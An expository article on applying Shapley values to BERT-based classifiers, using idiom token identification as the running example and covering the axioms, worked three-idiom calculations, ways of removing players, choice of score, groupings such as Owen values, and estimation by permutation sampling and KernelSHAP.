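# Shapley values for finding which linguistic information a BERT-based classifier relies on

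## What Shapley values and BERT-based classifiers are

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among the participants. Researchers in natural language processing apply it to text classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They treat expressions in the training data, words in the input or components of the network as the participants, and credit each with a share of the classifier's performance. From these shares they try to infer what kind of linguistic information the performance depends on.

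Idiom token identification is the task of telling whether an expression is used as an idiom or literally in a given sentence. For example, "blow the whistle" is an idiom for exposing wrongdoing in "She blew the whistle on her employer's accounts", but it is literal in "The referee blew the whistle after ninety minutes". A classifier could separate the two uses by topic, since the literal use tends to appear in text about football and the idiom in text about companies or ministries. It could also use wording, because "on" often follows the idiom. Syntax might be enough too, because the idiom has a fairly rigid form, and "blew two whistles" can hardly be figurative. The classifier may get the same score on a set of test sentences whichever of these it relies on, but its errors on other sentences can differ. For instance, a classifier that relies on topic could mark a sentence about a referee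 blowing the whistle on match-fixing as literal.

In *Shapley Idioms*, Nedumpozhimana, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) chose this task because earlier work on it had used topical, lexical and syntactic features. "Blow whistle" had the highest Shapley value of the 26 expressions they studied.

### BERT

BERT splits a text into tokens and converts each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. Each token's initial vector depends only on the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second of two input segments. At this stage, "whistle" has the same vector beside "referee" as beside "employer" if its position and segment are the same.

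The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over all the tokens in the sequence and mixes their information in proportion to those weights. After a few layers, the vector for "whistle" therefore differs from sentence to sentence. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two models. The smaller has 12 layers with 12 heads each, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. The larger has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million parameters. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, whereas in the GPT model of the time a token could draw only on the tokens to its left. This matters for an idiom because the decisive words ("on her employer's accounts") often come after it.

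BERT learns its parameters from about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. Its main training task is to predict the original tokens at a randomly chosen 15% of positions. The training procedure replaces 80% of these tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues varied the replacements because the mask token does not occur when people later use the model on a task, and they wanted to reduce that mismatch. Researchers have since also used the mask token to replace words they want to remove from an input.

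### Frozen vectors, fine-tuning and probes

There are two ways to build a classifier on BERT, and an attribution means something different in each.

One way to build a classifier on BERT is to leave BERT frozen. The researcher runs every sentence through the model once, stores the vectors, and trains a small separate classifier on them. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues did this by averaging the final-layer vectors of the words in each sentence and training a network with one hidden layer on the result. The network has about 77,000 parameters, and each training run took under two minutes on a laptop, which helps when a method requires hundreds of runs.

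The other way is fine-tuning. The researcher adds a single output layer, usually on top of the vector for a special token that opens every input, and continues training all of BERT's parameters on the labelled examples. This training changes the vectors. If a fine-tuned classifier relies on syntax, that may be partly because of the labelled examples, so the result may not apply to the original BERT. When the vectors are frozen, any linguistic information the small classifier gets from them was already there before it was trained.

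Fine-tuning BERT can perform only slightly better than training a classifier on its frozen vectors. Devlin and colleagues compared the two on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations. Fine-tuning the smaller BERT gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.4 on the development data. Frozen vectors from the last four layers gave 96.1, and the last layer alone gave 94.9. Even the input vectors, before any layer had mixed in context, reached 91.0. The classifier on top of the frozen vectors was a two-layer recurrent network, which can itself combine information from neighbouring words, so a good score is not always due to BERT.

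The same worry applies to probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether some property can be predicted from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a model $f$ that maps an input $x$ to a label and produces a representation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ along the way. The probe is a second classifier $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. If $f$ classifies sentiment, for example, $g$ might predict parts of speech. The simplest probe is linear, meaning it picks an answer using only weighted sums of the numbers in the vector.

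High accuracy shows that the property is decodable from the vectors. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, because the property may be absent or the probe too simple to find it. An accuracy of, say, 87.8% also doesn't mean much by itself, because probes recover a fair amount even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed also training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and reporting the difference between the two accuracies, which they called selectivity. According to Belinkov's account of their results, linear probes tended to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity.

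The more serious limitation is that $f$ and $g$ are trained separately, so a probe can find parts of speech in the vectors of a sentiment classifier that doesn't use them.

The idiom classifier on frozen vectors has the form of a probe, with idiomatic use as the property. Its success shows that BERT's sentence vectors contain information that separates figurative from literal uses. Shapley values are meant to help determine whether that information is topic, wording or syntax.

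### The Shapley value

Call the units among which the result is divided the players, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ of them. A coalition $S$ is a set of players that are present while all others are removed. Its worth $v(S)$ is the score it obtains, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the worth of the empty coalition, with every player removed. When player $i$ joins $S$, the worth changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of these contributions:

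$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights come from counting the orders in which the players can join a coalition one at a time. There are $n!$ possible orders. In $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them, the players who join before $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. The first factor counts the ways to arrange the players before $i$, and the second counts the ways to arrange those after. The formula is therefore the average, over all joining orders, of what $i$ adds when it joins. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

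The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, $1/n$, but there are far more coalitions of middling size than very small or very large ones, so each middling coalition counts for much less. With 26 players, what a player adds to the empty coalition has a weight of 1/26 in its Shapley value, while what it adds to any particular coalition of twelve has a weight of about one in 135 million. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, consider this a weakness. When they added randomly labelled points to a small training set, the original points lost over a quarter of their total Shapley value to the noise. The Banzhaf value, a related measure that weights all coalitions equally, did not change.

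The usual argument for Shapley's weights is that they are the only ones compatible with four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The values of all players sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- **Symmetry.** Two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- **Null player.** A player that never changes the worth of any coalition receives zero.
- **Additivity.** If the worth is the sum of two scores, each player's value is the sum of its values for the two scores taken separately.

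Some texts list three axioms instead of four. In Sobolev's version of the original axioms, given in *Shapley value*, efficiency applies to any group of players that accounts for the whole worth by itself, so the null player axiom follows from it. Additivity is the least intuitive of the four axioms and the most useful in practice, because it lets a researcher compute values for separate test sentences and add them up, provided the score is itself a sum over sentences.

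### Three idioms worked through

Suppose the training data consist of sentences with three idioms, a, b and c. A researcher trains the classifier on every combination of the three and measures each version on the same test sentences. The score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random idiomatic sentence above a random literal one. The empty coalition has no training data, so it gets 0.50, the level of chance.

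| Training data | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Three players can join in six orders. In the order a, b, c, idiom a raises the AUC from 0.50 to 0.70, b raises it to 0.72, and c raises it to 0.82. The gains in the other five orders are calculated the same way.

| Joining order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
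|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| a, c, b | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| b, a, c | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| b, c, a | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| c, a, b | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| c, b, a | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.11** | **0.11** | **0.10** |

The values sum to 0.32, which is the full AUC of 0.82 minus the 0.50 of the empty coalition, as efficiency requires.

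A simpler method, leave-one-out, needs only four of the eight training runs. It removes one player from the full set and records the drop in AUC, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Removing either a or b lowers the AUC from 0.82 to 0.80, so each scores 0.02. Removing c lowers it to 0.72, so c scores 0.10. The leave-one-out score for c is therefore five times that of a or b, even though c has the lowest Shapley value of the three.

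The reason is that a and b largely duplicate each other. We can write the worth as a sum that reproduces all eight scores: 0.50, plus 0.20 if a is present, plus 0.20 if b is present, plus 0.10 if c is present, minus 0.18 if a and b are both present. The 0.18 is an interaction, a part of the worth that no sum of separate contributions can capture. Here it measures the overlap between a and b.

The axioms determine how each part is divided. Idiom c doesn't affect the overlap, so by the null player axiom it gets no share of the 0.18. Idioms a and b affect it equally, so by symmetry and efficiency each takes half of the deduction, 0.09. By additivity, each idiom's shares can be summed, so a gets 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, b gets the same, and c keeps its 0.10. Any table of scores can be split into such parts, one for each group of players, which is essentially why only one rule can satisfy all four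 axioms.

Leave-one-out subtracts the whole overlap from both a and b, which leaves each with 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02. The three results add up to 0.14, so the other 0.18 of the improvement is left unassigned. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, reject leave-one-out, claiming that it fails their conditions for a fair valuation, which are symmetry, null player and additivity. But its definition satisfies all three. The axiom it violates is efficiency. Without efficiency, the other three do not single out the Shapley value, even up to a constant factor, contrary to what Ghorbani and Zou state.

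Their experiments are stronger evidence against leave-one-out. They planted wrong labels in three data sets and inspected the training examples in order of value, starting with the lowest. Shapley values found the wrong labels early with all three models they tried. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with logistic regression but was hardly better than random order with the other two models. Zhang and colleagues also produced the duplication problem deliberately, by taking a small two-dimensional data set in which only three training points had nonzero leave-one-out values and duplicating every point. All the leave-one-out values became zero, while most of the nonzero Shapley values remained nonzero.

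Leave-one-out is still suitable for some purposes. Someone who has to drop one idiom from the training set should drop a or b, and leave-one-out correctly identifies them. The Shapley values don't show that one of the two is nearly dispensable. They also don't show how much the value of b depends on whether a is in the set. Without a, b would be worth 0.20.

But the choice of method can change what we conclude about language from the same eight numbers. Suppose the literal and figurative uses of a and b differ sharply in topic, and those of c do not. Judging by leave-one-out, a contrast in topic would seem to make an idiom less useful for training. Judging by the Shapley values, it would seem to make almost no difference, since a gap of 0.01 in AUC could easily vanish with another set of test sentences. If we trained on each idiom alone, a and b would look twice as useful as c.

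### From game theory to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. He wanted to assign a number to the prospect of having to play a game, so that game theory could deal with games that depend on other games. He assumed that the players cooperate and can transfer the proceeds freely among themselves. The players don't have to be people, and in 2001 Lipovetsky and Conklin used the value to divide the explanatory power of a regression among its variables. Their method fits a new model for every subset of variables. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, among others, later avoided this refitting by keeping one trained model. They simulated the absence of a variable by averaging the model's predictions over values drawn from the training data.

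*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this line of work into a general tool called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The players are the input features of a single prediction, and their values sum to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentiment classifier applied to the text "Sorry! I wish that went better". The average output is 0.5 and the output for this text is 0.29, so the values of the words must sum to −0.21. In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou treated the training examples as the players instead.

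Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing explanation methods all have the same form, a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that the only method of this form that has three properties is the Shapley value. First, the base value and the feature numbers add up to the model's actual output. Second, a feature that is absent from the input gets zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

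This theorem is the main reason for SHAP's reputation as the principled choice, but it guarantees less than that reputation suggests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem holds only once somebody has fixed the worth of every coalition, and that it gives no guidance on how to do that. Lundberg and Lee defined the worth of a set of features as the model's expected output given those features alone. Most models cannot process an input with missing features, so this expectation has to be approximated, commonly by assuming that the features are independent of one another, which is not true of words in a sentence.

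## Choosing the players, the way to remove them and the score

The worth of each coalition for an idiom classifier depends on three choices: what the players are, how to remove a player, and which score to record. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing explanation methods by three similar choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The Shapley value is one option for the summary. The paper also recombines the options into more than 60 new methods, so the choices are largely independent. Two studies can therefore measure different things even if both report Shapley values for a BERT classifier.

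### Players in the data, the input and the model

In training-data attribution, the players are parts of the training set. Ghorbani and Zou define its general form, Data Shapley, using a training set $D$ with $n$ sources, a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ and a performance score $V$. Let $V(S)$ be the score of the model that $\mathcal{A}$ produces from the sources in $S$ alone. The value of source $i$, written $\phi_i(D,\mathcal{A},V)$, is its Shapley value with $V$ as the worth. Ghorbani and Zou emphasise that this value depends on the learning algorithm, the score and the rest of the training set, as well as on the source itself. For instance, the same example may matter more to a logistic regression than to a neural network.

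A source can be one labelled example or a whole set of them. Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 British health centres as the players and trained a model on their patients' records to predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease in the full data, but the Nottingham patients who developed it did not differ significantly in age from those who did not. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this mismatch explains the negative value.

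An idiom can be a source in the same sense, with all its training sentences added or removed together. Data Shapley is increasingly standard for judging data quality, particularly in health care, according to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024). It reached language research later. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) knew of no use of it in that field, and suggested using it to find which of two film-review sentences helps more when fine-tuning BERT. The idiom study by Nedumpozhimana and colleagues appeared a year later.

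Input attribution starts from a trained classifier. The players are parts of the text it reads, such as tokens, words or sentences. They can also be positions. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (Ács, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) divides responsibility among the positions around a target word. The players can also be parts of the network, such as the attention heads in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024).

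| Players | What happens to an absent player | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the training data, such as all sentences with one idiom | The researcher retrains the classifier without it | The learning algorithm and the test sentences | What helps the classifier learn? |
| Parts of the input, such as words or positions | The researcher masks, deletes or replaces it | The trained classifier | What moves its predictions? |
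| Parts of the model, such as attention heads | The researcher switches it off | The input and the other components | Which components carry the work? |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. "Blow whistle" was the most valuable expression for training, but the words "blew" and "whistle" may not affect the classifier's predictions. The classifier might have learned from the training sentences to tell office talk from physical events. In a test sentence about somebody hitting the roof, the decisive words might then be "meeting" or "tiles".

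The reverse can also happen. Suppose the classifier learns from twenty expressions that "on" after the noun suggests an idiom. Each expression may have a small training value, because the classifier can learn the same thing from the other nineteen, while "on" has a large input value in every test sentence. A high value for an attention head would show that the head matters, but not whether it carries information about topic or syntax.

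Training-data attribution has a further limit when BERT's vectors are frozen. Leaving out the sentences with "blow the whistle" removes them only from the small classifier's training data, and BERT's own training text very probably includes the phrase. The Shapley value therefore measures how much the sentences help the small classifier use BERT's vectors, not how BERT came to represent the idiom.

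### Ways of removing a player

Retraining for every coalition takes a lot of compute, but each resulting model is an ordinary classifier that takes ordinary sentences as input. Input features can also be removed by retraining, as in Lipovetsky and Conklin's regressions. But a classifier retrained without the word "referee" could learn to use "match" or "offside" instead, so the loss in score would show how replaceable "referee" is, not how much the original classifier relied on it.

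To study the original classifier, a researcher has to keep it fixed and change the text. The simplest change is to delete a word, such as "blew" from the example sentence, which leaves "She the whistle on her employer's accounts". This moves every later token one position to the left, and since BERT's initial vectors depend on position, it also changes the vectors of those tokens.

Masking a token keeps the other tokens in their positions. The usual substitute is the mask token from BERT's training, but Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) used the unknown-word token in *More Than Words*, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention replacing a word's vector with zeros. The text masker in SHAP uses the tokenizer's mask token by default, or an ellipsis if there is none. It can also collapse a run of masked tokens into a single mask. This shifts the positions of later tokens and hides how many words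 are missing, so a study should report this setting.

Another option is to fill the gaps with material from other texts, known as background data. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) initially used background data that included the separator token, which BERT uses to mark the end of a segment. When this token landed in the middle of a review, it changed the length of the text and received a high attribution. Switching to mask tokens solved the problem and made the method about 60 times faster, because it no longer had to run through the background texts.

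Covert and colleagues defend Lundberg and Lee's original definition, the expected output given the features that are present, arguing that only this choice is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. For text, it means filling each gap with many plausible words and averaging the classifier's outputs. In "She blew the … on her employer's accounts", almost every plausible filling is "whistle", so removing that word would hardly change the output. A word that the classifier ignores can also receive credit because it helps to predict a word that the classifier uses. The definition is therefore better suited to studying what information the words carry than to studying how the classifier uses them.

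Removing a component of the network usually means switching it off, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero. Each removal method defines a different worth for a set of players, and heavily masked inputs can distort the Shapley values in ways that need separate treatment.

### The score

A researcher can score a whole test set, for example by accuracy or AUC, or a single prediction, for example by the probability of the idiomatic class. Test-set scores are the natural choice for training-data attribution, since retraining affects the predictions for every sentence. Input attribution often uses scores for a single prediction, but Covert and colleagues also list methods that measure how much input features contribute to performance over a whole data set.

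A training expression can have a different value under AUC than under accuracy. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the sentences. If adding an expression with mostly idiomatic examples raises every sentence's predicted probability of being idiomatic without changing the order, the AUC stays the same. Accuracy can fall, because more literal sentences cross the 0.5 threshold. Researchers can break down an accuracy-based value by test sentence, but an AUC-based value only by pair, because AUC is an average over pairs of one idiomatic and one literal sentence.

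Nedumpozhimana and colleagues reported both an F1 score over all sentences together and the mean of the separate F1 scores for each expression. In one of the test sets they used, "make scene" had ten sentences and "hit roof" had five, so a sentence with "hit roof" weighs more in the mean than one with "make scene". If this mean served as the worth, training expressions that help with rare test expressions would gain value.

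For a single prediction, the main choice of score is between the probability $p$ and the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. SHAP's text example *Using custom functions and tokenizers* converts the probabilities into log-odds before computing the values. The choice can change whether words appear to interact. Suppose the log-odds of an idiomatic reading start at 0 and each of two words adds 2, whether or not the other is present. In log-odds, each word gets a value of 2 and there is no interaction. In probabilities, the first word added raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88, while the second raises it only to 0.98. Each word now gets a value of 0.24, and their interaction is −0.28. A researcher could mistake this interaction for evidence that the two words carry overlapping information, although it comes entirely from the scale.

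The order of the words can change as well. Take three words, a, b and c, with these log-odds:

| Words present | a | b | a, c | b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.993 |

With three players, the Shapley value of a minus that of b is half of $v(a) - v(b)$ plus half of $v(a,c) - v(b,c)$, because the other coalitions cancel out. The value of b is therefore higher by 0.5 in log-odds, but the value of a is higher by about 0.095 in probabilities. The order changes because b's large advantage over a when c is present falls in a range where the probability changes little with the log-odds. Log-odds are easier to justify when the classifier adds up evidence before a logistic output, while probabilities are closer to what a user of the classifier sees.

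Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that attention flow is a Shapley value for players in the same layer. To compute it, one treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow through the network. A coalition's score is the total flow through its members. As they point out, this score does not measure whether the prediction is correct, so a token with high attention flow may contribute nothing to the accuracy of an idiom classifier.

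### The empty coalition

The worth of the empty coalition, $v(\varnothing)$, often looks like a technicality. It enters the Shapley value of player $i$ only once, when $i$ joins first and adds $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. This marginal contribution has weight $1/n$. If a researcher raises $v(\varnothing)$ by $d$ and leaves every other coalition alone, the new value $\phi_i'$ satisfies

$$\phi_i' - \phi_i = \frac{0!\,(n-1)!}{n!}\,(-d) = -\frac{d}{n}$$

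Each of the $n$ values falls by $d/n$, so their sum falls by $d$, as efficiency requires. This does not change the differences between players, their ranks, or the correlation of their values with some other property, such as how rigid the syntax of each idiom is.

Setting $v(\varnothing)$ to 0 changes the ratios between the values. In the example with three idioms, $v(\varnothing)$ was 0.50 and the values were 0.11, 0.11 and 0.10. Setting it to 0 adds 0.167 to each, which gives 0.277, 0.277 and 0.267, so the value of idiom a is now about 4% higher than that of c, down from 10%. Signs can also change. With 26 expressions, the same change adds 0.019 to every value, so an expression with −0.01 would go from harmful to helpful. An expression that never lifts the AUC above chance would also receive 0.019, because it gets credit for the rise from 0 to 0.50 whenever it is added first.

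Game theory normally sets $v(\varnothing)$ to 0, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky include this in their definition. Researchers can safely follow this convention by subtracting 0.50 from every coalition's score, which leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. The convention causes problems only if they set the empty coalition to 0 and keep the raw AUC for the rest.

The right value for $v(\varnothing)$ depends on the score. In the test set with "make scene" and "hit roof", 61% of the sentences were idiomatic. A classifier that calls every sentence idiomatic would have an AUC of 0.50, an accuracy of 0.61 and, with idiomatic use as the positive class, an F1 score of 0.76. A researcher who uses F1 and sets $v(\varnothing)$ to 0 would therefore credit the training expressions with a large amount of performance that requires no learning.

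In input attribution, the empty coalition is a text with every word removed. Zafar and colleagues use the classifier's output on such a text as the zero point, while the original SHAP uses the average output over a data set. The formula $-d/n$ applies only when the zero point alone changes. Using the unknown token instead of the mask token for removed words changes the worth of every coalition with a missing word, which can alter the ranking.

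When the players are attention heads, the empty coalition has every head switched off, so no information passes between tokens. Its score depends on how the classifier uses BERT's output. A classifier that uses only the opening [CLS] token gets the same vector for every sentence and can do no better than chance. One that averages the vectors of all the words still has information about which words are in the sentence, so its empty coalition may score well above chance.

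### Groups as players

Researchers often want a single value for a group of tokens, such as a phrase, a sentence or a word that BERT has split. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that Shapley values make this easy, because the researcher can redefine the group as one player whose tokens all enter and leave each coalition together. Adding up the tokens' separate values can give a different result.

Suppose the score rises by 0.6 when "blew", "whistle" and "on" are all present, and does not rise otherwise. By symmetry and efficiency, each word gets 0.2. If "blew" and "whistle" are merged into one player, the score rises only when both the pair and "on" are present, so each of these two players gets 0.3. The pair therefore gets less than the total of 0.4 that its words got as separate players.

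The gain of 0.6 is an interaction, and the Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the players involved, so merging two of the three players reduces the number of shares from three to two. If an interaction involves $k$ members of a group and $m$ players outside it, the members receive $k/(k+m)$ of it in total as separate players, but $1/(1+m)$ as a merged group. The two fractions are equal only if $k = 1$ or $m = 0$. An interaction between two players always meets one of these conditions. In the example with three idioms, the only interaction was the overlap between a and b, so merging them gives 0.22, the sum of their separate values.

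Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the two calculations agree under stricter conditions. The model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups must be statistically independent. A BERT classifier applied to a sentence meets neither condition. Zafar and colleagues nevertheless justify adding up token values on the grounds that they sum to the full prediction. That guarantees the right total for the whole text, but not for any one sentence in it.

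Summed values also depend on how finely the input is divided. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a borrower will default from income and two counts of late payments, those under three months late and those over. The example borrower has none of the first kind and many of the second. Either the longer count or the income is enough to push the prediction close to 1, so each gets about 0.5. If the bank instead records the total number of late payments and the number over three months, three features are each sufficient alone and each gets a third. The share of late payments rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although the borrower and the predictions are the same. When late payments form a single player, they get 0.5 either way.

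BERT's tokenizer creates the same difficulty when it splits rare words. If a researcher adds up token values, a rare word may gain or lose credit only because it has more pieces. Making each word one player is safer for claims about words. GrammarSHAP treats the constituents of a parsed sentence as players, from single words up to the whole sentence.

Larger players also reduce the number of coalitions and can make the results look more stable. Zafar and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on film reviews that differed only in their random starting values. In 53% of the reviews, both classifiers had the same sentences in the top quarter, but the top quarter of tokens was never identical. Part of this difference is probably because a review has few sentences, and two or three items are easier to match exactly than fifty. The comparison with an untrained model fits this explanation, as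 the top sentences had no overlap in 49% of cases, against 8% for tokens. On Wikipedia articles, the two trained classifiers agreed less on sentences than on tokens.

Sometimes a researcher wants values for whole phrases and for the words in them. The Owen value provides both when the groups are fixed in advance. As *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it, the groups first play a game among themselves, and each group's payoff is then divided in a second game among its members. Both stages use the Shapley value. Let $M$ be the set of $m$ groups, and let player $i$ belong to group $G$ with $g$ members. Then

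$$\omega_i = \sum_{T \subseteq M \setminus \{G\}} \; \sum_{K \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|K|!\,(g-|K|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(Q \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q \cup K)\bigr]$$

where $Q$ contains all the players in the groups of $T$. Other groups are thus present in full or not at all, while the group of $i$ may be partly present. This amounts to averaging only over the joining orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another.

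In the example with "blew", "whistle" and "on", four of the six orders keep "blew" and "whistle" together. "On" arrives last in two of these and completes the set, so it gets 0.3. "Blew" and "whistle" each arrive last in one, so each gets 0.15. Their total is 0.3, the same as the pair got as a single player.

All three words are equally indispensable, yet "on" gets twice as much credit as either of the others, which violates symmetry. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show in *Dimensions of Power* that the Owen value satisfies efficiency and the null player axiom but not symmetry, because players in different groups are added to different coalitions. This matters to anyone who uses SHAP on text, because its partition method computes Owen values over a hierarchy of features, according to the SHAP documentation. These equal the ordinary Shapley values for linear models, but not in general.

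Naudot and colleagues also warn against comparing values from different groupings, since each grouping defines a different game. Without groups, "on" and "blew" both get 0.2. But "on" gets twice as much as "blew" if "blew" and "whistle" form a group, and half as much as "blew" if "whistle" and "on" form one. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning or by statistical dependence, and say there is no gold standard. They recommend trying several groupings, which here would at least show that the preposition's apparent importance depends on the grouping.

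## Estimating the values when there are too many combinations

An exact Shapley value requires the worth of all $2^n$ coalitions that $n$ players can form. Nine players have 512 coalitions, and 26 have 67,108,864. At one minute per training run, scoring every coalition of 26 idioms would take about 128 years, so the idiom study used a sample. Input attribution takes less computation because it doesn't require retraining the classifier. Timings in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) imply about 0.02 seconds per text for a BERT classifier on a fast graphics processor. At that speed, nine players take about ten seconds and 26 take more than two weeks. A text of 500 tokens has about $3 \times 10^{150}$ coalitions, too many for any computer to score.

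### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over joining orders, but uses only a random selection of them:

1. Draw a random order of the players.
2. Start from the empty coalition, add the players one at a time in that order, and score each new coalition.
3. Record how much the score changes when each player joins.
4. Repeat this for $m$ orders and average each player's changes.

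With 26 players, each order needs 25 new scores, because the empty and full coalitions need scoring only once. The method assumes that the orders are random and independent, but assumes nothing about how the players interact. Its estimates are correct on average for any $m$, but a single run can be far off. In the example with three idioms, whichever of a and b joins first adds 0.20, and the other adds 0.02. If a comes before b in all three orders of a sample, the estimates are 0.20 for a and 0.02 for b, although both have a true value of 0.11. An error this large, in favour of either a or b, occurs in a quarter of all samples of three orders.

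van Campen, Hamers and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value*, reduce this risk by making each player occupy every position equally often. They draw $t \cdot n$ random orders and split them into $n$ groups of $t$. To estimate the value of player $i$, they go to each order in group $j$, swap $i$ with whoever is in position $j$, and record what $i$ now adds. They then return to the original orders and do the same for the next player. With three orders, idiom a now joins once in first place, where it adds 0.20, and once in last place, where it adds 0.02. Only its contribution from second place is left to chance, so the estimate is either 0.14 or 0.08.

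This structured sampling reduced the average error by almost 30% for the same number of orders. If the researcher scores each marginal contribution separately, it needs about twice as many scores as permutation sampling, which uses each coalition's score for two successive players. Structured sampling then has little advantage, because doubling the number of ordinary random orders would also reduce the error by about 30% (sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws). But the swapped versions of one order involve only $n+1$ different coalitions in total, as many as the order itself, so a researcher who stores and reuses the scores gets the improvement with almost no extra computation.

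### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced as part of SHAP, replaces the average over orders with a regression. It looks for one number $\phi_i$ per player such that adding up the numbers of the players present comes as close as possible to the worth of each coalition:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\varnothing \neq S \neq N} k(|S|)\Bigl[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad k(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

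The numbers must also satisfy $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. The weight $k$, called the Shapley kernel, is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so KernelSHAP always includes both (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025, *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*). If the sum runs over all coalitions, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) trace this result to a 1988 proof by Charnes and others in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*.

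For three players, the kernel gives every coalition of one or two players the same weight, 1/3, so ordinary least squares is enough. Fitting the six scores in the idiom example, with the three values constrained to sum to 0.32, gives 0.11, 0.11 and 0.10. These are the correct Shapley values, even though no sum of separate contributions can reproduce all six scores.

KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel and fits the regression to that sample. With 26 players, 27% of the draws contain either a single player or all but one. Each coalition's score helps estimate every player's value, and a computer can score the coalitions in parallel, whereas permutation sampling builds them up one player at a time. The method does not assume that the worth is additive, but interactions act as noise in the regression, so the more the players interact, the more coalitions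 it needs.

A simple refinement is to score each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other players. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why this helps. Any worth splits into an odd part, $\frac{1}{2}[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)]$, and an even part, $\frac{1}{2}[v(S) + v(N \setminus S)]$, and the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The value of idiom a, for instance, is a weighted sum of the differences between each coalition that contains a and its complement:

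$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.82 - 0.50) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.72 - 0.60) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.80 - 0.70) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.70 - 0.80) = 0.11$$

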